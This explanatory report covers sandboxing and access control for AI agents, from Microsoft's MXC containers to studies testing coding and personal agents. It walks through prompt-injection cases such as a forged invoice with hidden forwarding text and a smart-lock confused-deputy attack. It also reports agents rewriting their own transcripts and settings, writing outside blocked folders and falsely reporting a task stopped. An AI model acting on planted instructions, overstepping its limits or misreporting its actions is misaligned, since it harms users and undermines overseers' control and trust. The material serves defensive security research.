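Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container:

| Type | How it isolates the work | Suited to |
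|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricts a program's access to files and the network, within the user's own session | Quick jobs, such as running code a model has just written |
| Session | Separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Long jobs and agents that operate applications |
| WSL | Linux environment inside Windows | Development tools made for Linux |
| Micro-VM (experimental) | Small virtual machine, separated by the processor's hardware | Riskier work, such as running untrusted code |

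Containers for the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) became generally available shortly before MXC did. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that companies can use Intune, Microsoft's service for managing employees' devices, to disable the containers or restrict where their software comes from.

Process containers also work on macOS and Linux, where MXC has no sandbox technology of its own and translates the policy into whatever the system provides. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* lists the underlying technologies as AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. One policy therefore doesn't give the same protection on every system. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on a personal website, records Simon Willison's complaint that the macOS version can't allow or block particular websites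 by name. Microsoft's documentation suggests putting the list of websites in a separate proxy instead.

A good policy is hard to write because nobody knows in advance every file a job will need. For example, the website agent might try to open a folder of fonts that its policy doesn't mention. MXC has three modes to help with this.

- In enforcement mode, MXC blocks the attempt.
- In learning mode, MXC blocks the attempt and records it in a report, so the developer can see why the job failed and add the folder.
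- In permissive mode, MXC records the attempt but lets it through. Other Windows protections still apply.

Only process containers on Windows produce these reports. Permissive mode lets a developer collect a complete list in one run, whereas a job in learning mode may stop at the first missing file. But permissive mode doesn't restrict the agent, so an agent that reads a planted instruction during the trial can act on it. The list also shows what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the agent looked through the payroll folder unnecessarily, a policy copied from the report would let it do so again.

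### Which agents use the containers

When MXC became generally available, Microsoft said it was supported by GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and Nvidia's OpenShell. Support in Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast was to come later. Windows does not automatically put every agent in a container. As Clubic points out, the protection depends on whether the developer has built in MXC and which tasks the agent runs inside it.

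In GitHub Copilot, "support" means a sandbox, which became generally available on the same day as MXC in the Copilot app, the command-line version and some sessions of the code editor VS Code. A policy can control, among other things, access to the internet, to local networks and to the stored credentials that Copilot could otherwise use to change code on GitHub (GitHub, 2026). In the app, developers turn the sandbox on for each project. A company can make it compulsory and set rules that its developers cannot weaken.

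The sandbox applies to the tools and commands that Copilot starts, not to the model. According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent usually runs in the user's session, and its tool calls can run in containers. The harness therefore stays outside the containers, as does any tool that the developer has not moved into one.

Jaloza (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, announced that Copilot would soon choose between a model on the device and a larger one in the cloud. A local model can keep the prompt on the machine, but Exame notes that its tools may still use the network, so the session isn't necessarily offline. Even with a local model, an agent's commands inherit the permissions of the account that runs them unless a container restricts them.

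### How strong the containers are

During the preview, Microsoft warned in a notice that some of the policies MXC generated were "overly permissive" and that developers should not treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, a barrier meant to hold against a deliberate attack. Microsoft removed the notice on 6 October 2026, the day before the stable release. The notes in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* still recommend treating the containers as a guardrail against accidents, because the gap on macOS remained, the micro-VMs were still experimental, and GitHub's documentation described Copilot's sandbox as a lighter form of isolation.

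Process containers share a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program out. Microsoft gave a similar reason for developing micro-VMs. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and proposes hardware separation for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code. According to its documentation, one of the two experimental micro-VM versions starts in about a tenth of a second and uses about 100 MB of memory. If those figures hold up in ordinary use, speed will be a weak reason for choosing a process container for risky work.

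Microsoft made a firmer commitment about the agent workspace, saying in 2025 that it uses recognised security boundaries and that the company would defend them under its existing rules for fixing security flaws.

When MXC appeared on the discussion site Hacker News in October, some programmers welcomed a single policy for three operating systems, since setting up each system's sandbox correctly is hard. Others distrusted the code. One had almost no confidence in it and thought the documentation read as if a language model had been told to make things work no matter what. Another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence.

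### Controls that companies are still waiting for

As of October 2026, Microsoft had not yet released several of the controls that matter most to employers. Administrators will be able to use Intune to set their own limits on process containers, whatever the agent's developer has allowed. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, will help separate an agent's actions from those of the employee it works for. Agent 365, a service for supervising agents, will let a security team follow one agent's activity and cut off its access without interrupting the employee's work.

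Until the Intune controls arrive, companies depend largely on the policies that each agent's developer provides, except where a product such as Copilot has its own management settings. Companies also have to decide what the rules should be. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) gives two examples, which folders a customer-service agent may open and whether a finance agent may combine customers' spreadsheets. It also cites a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of 1,250 professionals at large companies had used AI tools against their employer's policy. Since written rules evidently aren't enough to control what employees do, there is little reason to rely on them for agents.

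### Changing a file and sending it

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the total in a report in the Documents folder and email it to a colleague. Suppose also that the agent runs in an agent workspace, its mail tool is a registered connector, and the proxy works as Microsoft announced.

1. An administrator has already turned on the feature, and Windows has created an account and a session for the agent.

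2. The model chooses to open the report, and the agent asks for access to the folder. The user has picked "ask every time", so Windows displays a request and the user agrees.

3. The agent opens the report in a word processor and types the new total. When it saves the file, the kernel checks that the agent's account may write to that folder. Windows attributes the change to the agent, not the user.

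4. The model produces a call to the mail tool, with the colleague's address and the report as an attachment. The harness sends the call to the proxy. The proxy confirms that the user has approved this agent for this tool, records the call and passes it on.

5. The agent may now ask the user to approve the message. Microsoft's description of Copilot Actions says only that it "may request" approval for sensitive steps, so the user can't count on seeing every message first.

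6. The connector passes the message to the mail service, which delivers it.

As in the invoice example, these checks cover only access and don't verify that the total or the address is right. If the total is wrong, the user can restore an older copy of the report, if one exists, but the colleague will already have the wrong figure.

The same request works differently with a coding agent whose commands run in a process container. Suppose the container's policy allows changes in the report's folder and blocks the network. The agent can correct the total, but a script that tries to send the report fails, even if the model was tricked into writing it. If the policy allows connections to the mail service, the script can send the report to any address. If the harness has a mail tool that runs outside the container, that tool can send the report even when the container blocks the network.

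### Microsoft's warnings and users' objections

Microsoft tells users to read about the security implications before they enable an agent. It warns that models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", and that malicious text in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Running the agent in a separate account limits the damage from such errors and attacks but doesn't prevent them. For example, an agent that misunderstands a request to tidy the Documents folder can still delete files there, because it has full permission to do so.

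HotHardware's *Microsoft Responds To Security Concerns Over Windows 11's Agentic AI Shift* also objects that users still give a fallible agent access to much of their data, and it advises them to keep good backups. GeekWire reports that, since the backlash against the phrase "agentic OS", Davuluri has said Windows will go on serving people while it adds work for agents. People can at least decline the preview's features, which stay off until an administrator enables them.

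### Moving the agent to a server

Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows machine in a data centre, instead of on the user's computer. The company manages the Cloud PC through Intune and can delete it and start another if an attacker takes over the agent. In June 2026, Microsoft described the service as generally available and recommended it for companies that run many agents under central rules. Microsoft plans to add MXC so that one policy can cover agents on laptops and in the cloud.

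Running the agent on a Cloud PC protects the laptop better than any local container. But an agent that prepares invoices still needs the invoices and a way to send them, so the company has to connect the Cloud PC to its files and mail. Deleting the Cloud PC doesn't undo what the agent has already done through those connections.

### OpenClaw and OpenShell

OpenClaw and OpenShell appear together in Microsoft's announcements, but Microsoft made neither. OpenClaw is a personal agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, who, according to Developments Today's *Microsoft wants AI agents to be useful without being reckless*, now works at OpenAI. OpenShell is Nvidia's software for containing agents.

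OpenClaw's gateway connects the agent to the user's messaging apps, and its nodes carry out the agent's commands on particular devices. On Windows, MXC can now protect both while they run, and a companion app sets them up. Microsoft demonstrated this on stage with an agent that tried and failed to delete the files on a desktop.

OpenShell adds another layer between an agent and MXC. Clubic reports that it adds to MXC's file rules, tightens its network rules, controls which model services the agent can use and manages the agent's credentials. Nous Research plans to use both layers in the Windows version of its Hermes Agent. Whether that agent could open a file would then depend on OpenShell's rules, the container's policy and the Windows account's ordinary permissions.

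In the Hacker News discussion, a developer who builds on OpenShell asked why every company ships its own sandbox software instead of agreeing on a common way to write policies. Another commenter replied that MXC has to work on several operating systems, a requirement OpenShell does not meet. MXC can serve as a shared base, as it does for OpenShell on Windows, but an administrator who uses both must still keep two sets of rules consistent.

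### Phones and actions offered by apps

Android and iOS have long run each app in its own sandbox, which isolates apps more strongly than desktop systems do. An assistant can't directly open another app's files, so Google and Apple have given apps a way to offer it particular actions.

Android's version is AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16 in 2025. The developer of a notes app, for example, can offer a function for creating notes, along with a description of the function and a list of its arguments. Android keeps an index of these functions. An assistant searches the index, picks a function and sends Android a request to run it. The notes app then runs the function with its own data and permissions. This is much like an MCP tool call, except that the operating system carries the request from one app to the other.

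Apple's App Intents, introduced with iOS 16 in 2022, work in a similar way. The developer defines an action and its parameters, and Siri, Spotlight search or the Shortcuts automation app can run it. The developer can require the user to unlock the phone or confirm the action first.

In both designs, the app's developer decides which actions exist. If the notes app offers no function for deleting notes, the assistant can't delete one this way. The company behind the operating system decides who may call the actions. In Android 16, a caller needed a permission that only privileged system apps could hold, so users could not grant it to an assistant downloaded from the app store. Apple designed App Intents for its own system features and gave other companies' assistants no general way to call apps' actions. On Windows, by contrast, the user or an administrator approves each agent's access to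 a tool.

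## Which operating-system protections do today's agents lack?

Accounts, containers and phone sandboxes limit an agent from the outside. An ordinary operating system also has internal protections. It keeps running programs apart, limits how much of the machine each can use, and keeps records that the programs can't change. In *Ring-0 by Default*, an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues took a list of such mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in today's agents. They found that more than half had no counterpart.

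The title refers to a processor's privilege levels, or rings. The kernel runs at ring 0, which has the most privileges, and ordinary programs run at a level with fewer. An agent is an ordinary program, so the comparison is figurative. It describes how every tool call within the agent has the same authority, whether the instruction came from the user, a web page or a downloaded skill (a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do).

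### The agent as an operating system

AIOS and MemGPT treat the agent as an application and put new system software beneath it. Li and colleagues instead treat the agent itself as the operating system if it meets three criteria: it shares resources among concurrent activities, controls access through a fixed interface, and keeps state between sessions. The activities can include background jobs and sub-agents (agents that the first one starts to do part of the work), and the interface is the tool call. The five agents that qualify are Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT. A program that calls tools but remembers nothing afterwards meets only the second criterion.

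A web browser with many open tabs would arguably meet the criteria too, so they don't show that agents are a new kind of operating system. They describe software that handles tasks for several parties at once, which is enough reason to ask whether the software keeps those parties' data and tasks separate.

Agents gained these functions in about three years, without most of the protections that operating systems had built up over five decades. Li and colleagues attribute this to agent developers having treated the model as a cooperative part of the product, whereas operating-system designers assume that a running program may be hostile.

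### 116 mechanisms and five verdicts

The textbook list has 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, networking, scheduling and time. Li and colleagues looked for an agent counterpart to each mechanism in product documentation, open source code, and research from 2022 to 2026, then gave each mechanism one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ("isomorphic") | Works much as it does in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
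| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that doesn't cover every route | A limit on folders that only the file tool applies | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Changed ("mutated") | Exists, but works differently enough that the usual reasoning fails | A log of actions that the agent can rewrite | 14 |
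| Novel | A problem that operating systems don't have | Tokens, a computing resource that is also money | 9, all counted above |

The first four rows already add up to 116, so "novel" is an extra label on mechanisms already counted in those rows. In the study's tables, six of the nine novel mechanisms are labeled missing, including a limit on tokens. The choice of what to do next and the clock are labeled changed, and a way to confirm which agent sent a message is labeled degraded.

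Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system appears to have protection. A user who sees the file tool block access to files outside the project folder may reasonably conclude that the agent can't reach them.

The gaps are largest in resource accounting, where all six mechanisms are missing, and in file storage, where nine of twelve are. Seven of the 11 equivalents are ordinary functions. The other four are protections, such as sandboxing, and all work at the border between the agent and the computer.

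Starting from operating-system textbooks rather than known attacks can reveal gaps nobody has attacked yet. For example, an operating system has a clock that programs can read but not set, while an agent receives the date as text. Li and colleagues found no existing classification of agent attacks with a category for this weakness. Their tests showed that it is real but narrower than the textbook comparison alone would suggest. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the model checked the computer's clock, but a false time from a tool fooled the agent in all 15 runs.

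The count of 65 is less exact than it looks, because at least five of the missing entries are cross-references to gaps already listed under another subsystem. For example, limits on groups of processes appear under both isolation and resource accounting. The count also gives a missing crash report the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. Some mechanisms may not need a second version inside the agent, because the computer's operating system still supplies them for the agent as a whole. The overall pattern, in which agents have the functions of an operating system but lack most of its protections, is more convincing than the total.

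### A rule, a check and a sandbox

Li and colleagues separate "equivalent" from "degraded" using a test from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The test is for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach a resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, so that the programs it governs can't alter it, and verifiable, which means small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

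Suppose a company writes "never open the payroll folder" in its assistant's standing instructions. However it is worded, this rule meets none of Anderson's criteria. The model can bypass it, because nothing stops a tool call that breaks the rule. It isn't tamper-proof, because it sits in the same input as the documents the model reads, and text in one of those documents can override it. Nobody can verify that it works, because nobody can work out in advance how a neural network will respond to every possible input. Li and colleagues judge that training a model to prioritize its developers' instructions partly meets the bypass criterion but fails the other two.

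The rule is still worth writing. It will probably prevent many honest mistakes, and it costs one line.

The company could instead have the harness inspect each tool call before running it and refuse any that names the payroll folder. The model's output can't change this check as long as the agent can't edit the harness's settings. Li and colleagues rate interception of tool calls as impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and partly verifiable, but they note that a check governs only the calls that pass through it. If the check is in the file tool, it doesn't restrict what the agent's other tools can open.

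With a sandbox, the kernel blocks access to the folder no matter which tool requests it. Li and colleagues give sandboxes full marks on all three criteria. That seems generous for real products, given the weaknesses of Microsoft's containers, but fair for the design. However, if the assistant needs to read payroll files to do its job, the sandbox must allow it to.

### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

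Documentation often doesn't show whether code enforces a limit or the limit is only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three products used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued a fixed series of tool calls, to test whether the harness would stop an action regardless of what the model might choose. In real-model runs, the model received a task and made its own decisions, usually five times for each combination of product and setting. If a harmful action succeeds in a scripted run but never occurs with a real model, the protection comes from the model's behaviour and could disappear with the next model.

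The researchers judged each result by the state of the container rather than the agent's report, which could be wrong. In one early run, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused.

Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the analysis had predicted. For seven more, the experiments refined the description but didn't change the verdict. Two moved from "missing" to "degraded" because the products did have ways to identify a running task and the sender of a message, though unreliable ones. From the documents, agents had appeared to have no stable way to do either.

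The products limited access in individual tools rather than across the whole process. In the most permissive setting, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, and that restriction did not apply to the agent's other tools. In all five Gemini CLI runs with a real model, the file ended up outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Under stricter settings, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval request both worked.

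All three agents could also change their own settings files in the permissive mode, but the experiment did not show that the product would adopt the changes.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a model as a monitor that approves or blocks actions. When Li and colleagues made the monitor fail, for instance by returning an empty reply, both products safely blocked the action in all ten combinations, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Codex CLI's monitor approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. However, both monitors read text that the agent had written, so the agent supplies some of the evidence used to judge it. Li and colleagues did not try to mislead the monitors, so they did not test their concerns about tampering.

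An operating system's kernel logs what programs do, and ordinary programs can't edit that log. An agent's record is its transcript, a file on the computer where the agent runs. In permissive mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts. Gemini CLI tried and failed, but only because a filter meant for another purpose blocked the attempt.

The agent also loads the transcript when a user resumes an old session. None of the three products checked that it was genuine. In all 24 runs, they accepted a record inserted by the researchers as the user's own. Someone would already need access to the user's files to insert a record, but the possibility means that an investigator can't take the transcript as proof of what the user asked for or what the agent did.

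Notes have a similar weakness. An agent reads its saved notes as instructions in its next session, and deleting the notes file leaves a copy in the transcript.

In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. Under least privilege, a sub-agent that only has to summarise a web page would start with much less authority than its parent, but these sub-agents received the same authority. This undercuts a common reason for splitting work among agents, since a sub-agent that reads untrusted pages is no safer than its parent if it can do everything the parent can.

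Stopping a task was unreliable too. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Claude Code reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background processes.

### The same model under three harnesses

In the network test, the agent's task was to fetch a page from a machine on the internal network. Scripted runs had shown that none of the three harnesses blocked every route to that machine, so with a real model the outcome depended on the model's actions. In a separate test, the agent's task was to read a secret, such as a login key, belonging to another running program. The table shows how often each agent reached the machine or revealed the secret.

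| Product | Reached the internal machine | Revealed the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Code | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference between one and none is not meaningful. But if two products were equally likely to reach the machine, a split of five to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The model was the same in each case. Li and colleagues suggest that the instructions, the choice of tools and the tool descriptions made the difference, though they did not test these separately. Codex CLI, for example, has no built-in tool for fetching web pages.

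They attribute the differences in the secrets test to the model rather than the harness. That is true in the sense that no harness prevented the disclosure. But one model can't by itself account for three different results, so their explanation for the network test also fits here.

Neither test supports a ranking of the products. Claude Code never reached the internal machine but revealed the secret in four of five runs. A model's caution in one situation is poor evidence that it will be cautious in another, even within the same product.

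### How far the results reach

The experiments covered one model and fixed versions of three products, which change often. The products ran with nobody there to approve or refuse requests, so the study didn't test human approval, a protection that matters in ordinary use. A person might notice an odd request and refuse it, or might approve everything out of habit. The study measured whether limits hold and didn't measure how often attackers succeed.

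A larger limitation is that 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. Experiments, earlier research or both support the other 32. Li and colleagues estimate that at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if the 84 verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. Testing changed two of 25 verdicts, or 8%. At that rate, about seven of the 84 would change, and subtracting seven from the 65 mechanisms judged missing leaves 58, exactly half of 116. But the researchers chose the 25 because they were safe to test or because the documents left doubt, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

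Security verdicts based on reading alone also call for caution. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a layer of controls for agents and tested it on a benchmark of 313 cases. The benchmark exposed four implementation faults that design review had missed. Reading can more easily show that a protection is absent than that it works, so the 65 "missing" verdicts are probably more reliable than the 11 "equivalent" ones.

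### Two other studies with the same comparison

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested personal agents like OpenClaw, a different class of product that answers messages, uses its owner's accounts and installs skills made by strangers. Besides OpenClaw itself, they tested IronClaw, a version built for security; Nanobot, which is deliberately small; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's system for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They devised 16 attacks by someone who can send the agent messages or supply it with a skill, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular product.

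| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the computer and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
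| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Every product let one user obtain another user's data and could send messages to people who had not contacted it. Pirch and colleagues trace much of this to the lack of anything like separate processes. Tools leave their results in one shared context, where data from one tool can influence the next.

The two studies assign operating-system roles differently. One treats the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel and the context as memory. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor and leave both out of their map. As a result, the mixing of different users' data in one context is a central finding in the first study but barely appears in Li and colleagues' work.

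Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents because companies control their tools and environments more tightly. The experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI suggest that coding agents still have the same kinds of gaps, at least in the permissive settings.

The attacks in the table ran with an open-weight Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from seven to six on IronClaw and from 16 to five on OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues did not reword the failed attacks on OpenClaw for the new model, and they expect that more careful wording would have worked better. Still, the drop shows how much a product with few checks of its own can depend on the model to refuse attacks. The product's owner could lose most of that protection by switching to a cheaper model.

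*When the Agent Becomes the Kernel* (Zhang, Sun and Shi, 2026) takes a third view. According to Li and colleagues, it describes the agent as having kernel-level authority but lacking a trusted mechanism that checks each access, which is Anderson's reference monitor. The three studies variously compare the agent or its model to a kernel, a processor and a user, but agree that the checks have to be outside the model. *AgentKernel* reaches a similar conclusion from a builder's perspective, and adds that the ordinary kernel's controls are insufficient because they can't govern, for example, which content may enter the model's context.

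### Is a sandbox around the whole agent enough?

If a sandbox meets all of Anderson's criteria, one option is to put the entire agent in it and not secure the agent's interior. There is evidence that sandboxing helps a lot. In Jing's benchmark, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's actions ran directly and 7.7% of the time with every layer of control in place. Adding the operating system's sandbox to the other layers cut the rate from 30.8% to 7.7%, stopping about three quarters of the attacks that those layers had let through.

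OpenClaw and NemoClaw offer a more direct test, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The sandboxed version stopped four of the five attacks on the computer and the agent's own files, and one of the two in the category of messages and web access. It stopped none of the nine attacks on tools, on the separation of users, skills and memory, or on logs. (The comparison is not perfect, since NemoClaw also filters network traffic and the two ran on different messaging services.)

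This is what one would expect from a single boundary around everything. The boundary can't separate two users' conversations, an agent from its log, or a sub-agent from its parent, because both members of each pair are inside it. It also can't limit how much the agent spends on tokens while the agent has an open connection to a model.

The missing protections matter little for some jobs. Suppose a coding agent works for one person on a disposable copy of a project, with no stored credentials and no network access except to the model. The worst likely outcome is bad code and a wasted budget, and the owner can review the code before using it. A sandbox, a spending limit and a copy of the log kept elsewhere would cover most of the risk.

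The invoice assistant is harder to sandbox because it needs to read the invoices and send mail. A sandbox can protect the rest of the disk, but it can't stop an instruction planted in an invoice from changing who receives the mail.

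## How can the system layer restrict what an agent does?

A sandbox can't stop an agent from following an instruction planted in an invoice because it has no information about which payment or email the user wanted. To stop this, a system would have to combine information about who is asking, where each piece of data came from and what the task requires. *AgentKernel* describes a layer that would do this at every stage, from identifying the agent to logging its actions. It is a design without published measurements, so the evidence comes from narrower systems that researchers have built and tested.

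CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL with newer models. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules written for the task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks the path data has taken before it reaches a sensitive tool. SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control, in which the system applies fixed rules that the programs under it can't change.

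### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is the set of actions it can take in a particular task once the system enforces every limit. It is the intersection of three sets:

```
effective authority = what the user may do
                      ∩ what the agent may do
                      ∩ what the task needs
```

The system allows an action only if it is in every set. Similarly, in AgentKernel, the developer must have declared an action, the operator must have granted it, and the current context must allow it. Even if the operator allows every tool, the developer's limits still apply.

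Suppose Dana, a clerk, tells an agent, "Pay this morning's invoice from Northfield Print." The invoice, for €1,840, arrived by email. Clerks may pay up to €5,000 to the bank accounts listed in the company's supplier register, but only the manager may change the register. The agent may pay up to €2,000. It also works for the manager, so its own permissions include changing the register.

| Action | Dana may | Agent may | Task needs | Result |
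|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Look up Northfield's account in the register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay €1,840 to that account, once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the invoice to someone else | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open the payroll folder | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Change Northfield's account in the register | No | Yes | No | Refused |

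Suppose the email is a forgery. It gives a new account number for Northfield and contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The intersection rules out both paying the new account and forwarding the invoices. Dana may not change the register or pay an account that isn't in it, and paying one invoice doesn't require forwarding ten others.

The first two sets are stored permissions that code can look up. The third has to be inferred from Dana's sentence, and if a model does this after reading the email, the attacker can influence the result. In Progent and CaMeL, a model infers it from the request alone and writes it as a list of rules (Progent) or a short program (CaMeL). SEAgent relies on general rules about where data may flow instead of estimating what the task needs.

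### Identity and delegation

In AgentKernel, each agent has an identity card, signed by a central registry, that records who developed it, what code it runs, who operates it and where. AgentKernel's trusted core holds the agent's private key, so the agent's own code never handles it. The company's payment system could then verify which agent sent a request instead of relying on a name the agent supplied.

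The same scheme limits sub-agents. A sub-agent can receive only permissions that its parent has, and its card expires no later than the parent's. Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all sub-agents beneath it. A sub-agent that reads the PDF invoice could have access to only that file. In Li and colleagues' tests of coding agents, by contrast, sub-agents could write wherever their parents could.

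Ji and colleagues show why a system also needs to know who started a request. In their example, a user installs a search agent from an unverified source. It has hidden instructions to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent can't access the lock, but the lock agent can, and it opens the door. Security researchers would call the lock agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. SEAgent blocked the attack because it recorded the whole path from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the lock. The evidence is one worked case, since no large benchmark of such attacks existed.

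Verifying an agent's identity does little to show what instructions it is following. Dana's agent could have a valid card and still be acting on the forged email.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

AgentKernel labels incoming content by its source, so the Northfield email would enter as external text. Filters then check for known attack phrases, text that seems meant to manipulate the agent, and attacks spread over several messages. They might well catch the hidden instruction, but "our bank details have changed" would be harder for them to detect because honest suppliers also write it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, three detectors of planted instructions missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

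CaMeL doesn't need to recognise the attack. One model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program for the task. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. For Dana's request, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Northfield Print", date="today")
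amount  = reader_model("What is the amount due?", email)
account = supplier_register("Northfield Print")
pay(account, amount)
```

The planning model never sees the email, so the hidden text can't add a forwarding step. It could still trick the second model into returning €1,990 instead of €1,840. CaMeL can also apply rules to the values passed to a tool, but someone has to write a rule that catches the wrong amount, for example by comparing it with the purchase order.

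Ji and colleagues showed that an agent can follow a correct plan with a false value. A homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, credits CaMeL with blocking leaks when an attacker alters a recipient's address.

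The rules in force may explain the difference. A rule could refuse every ID that comes from an untrusted message, but it would also have blocked the honest request, because the homeowner had asked the agent to take the ID from the message. The company has the same problem when a new supplier's account number appears only on its first invoice. No rule about sources can show that the number is genuine, so someone has to confirm it another way, such as by phoning the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

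Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, where one agent passes work to another. They had three CaMeL agents summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. Each agent kept to its own plan, but the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

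Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The current interpreter can miss indirect dependence, for example when an untrusted value determines which of two trusted values the program uses. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the current code than for the protocol.

### Rules on memory

The forged email could do harm later even if the first payment fails. Suppose the agent saves a note that Northfield has a new account number. A month later a genuine invoice arrives, and the agent finds the note when it prepares the payment.

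In AgentKernel, every saved item carries separate labels for trustworthiness and confidentiality. AgentKernel would trace each note to the passages that support it and label it based on those passages. The bank-account note would remain untrusted, but a note about Dana's preferred date format would not. It would be simpler to give everything saved from a session the worst labels found in it, but a session with a user's preference, a private email and a web page would then produce only notes marked untrusted and secret, and most would be unusable. An attacker who blurs the boundary between two passages might get a note a better label than it deserves, but the design accepts this risk to keep the memory usable.

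After each request, SEAgent clears the agent's context and the record of where data has travelled. When a new request arrives, a model chooses which earlier messages and tool results are relevant. SEAgent puts these back into the context and restores the record of where they came from. The bank-account details would therefore return with a record of the email that contained them.

### Permission for each tool call

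AgentKernel first checks tool calls against fixed rules. It uses a model only when the rules don't make clear whether to allow a call, or when the call could have serious effects. SEAgent and Progent show two quite different ways to write the rules.

SEAgent's basic rules depend mainly on labels that people or models give each tool in advance. The labels cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy and whether it is personal. Once unfiltered information from an outside source has reached the agent, one rule blocks calls to tools that change something important. Rules can also allow a call or leave the decision to the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

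That rule would stop the forged invoice, but probably every genuine one too. With the mailbox labelled as an unfiltered outside source and the payment tool as highly sensitive, the agent couldn't pay an invoice after reading it. An administrator could have SEAgent ask Dana instead, or write an exception that checks the payee.

Progent checks both the tool and its arguments, and refuses any call that no rule allows. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model writes a set of rules from the user's request. For Dana, they might say:

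```
allow find_email         when sender = "Northfield Print"
allow supplier_register  when name = "Northfield Print"
allow pay                when payee = "Northfield Print"
                         and amount <= 2000
```

The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If not, the change takes effect immediately. For example, when the agent reads the invoice, the limit of €2,000 becomes exactly €1,840. A change that would allow previously refused calls needs approval, so a model fooled by the hidden text might propose a rule that allows forwarding emails, but it couldn't put that rule into effect on its own.

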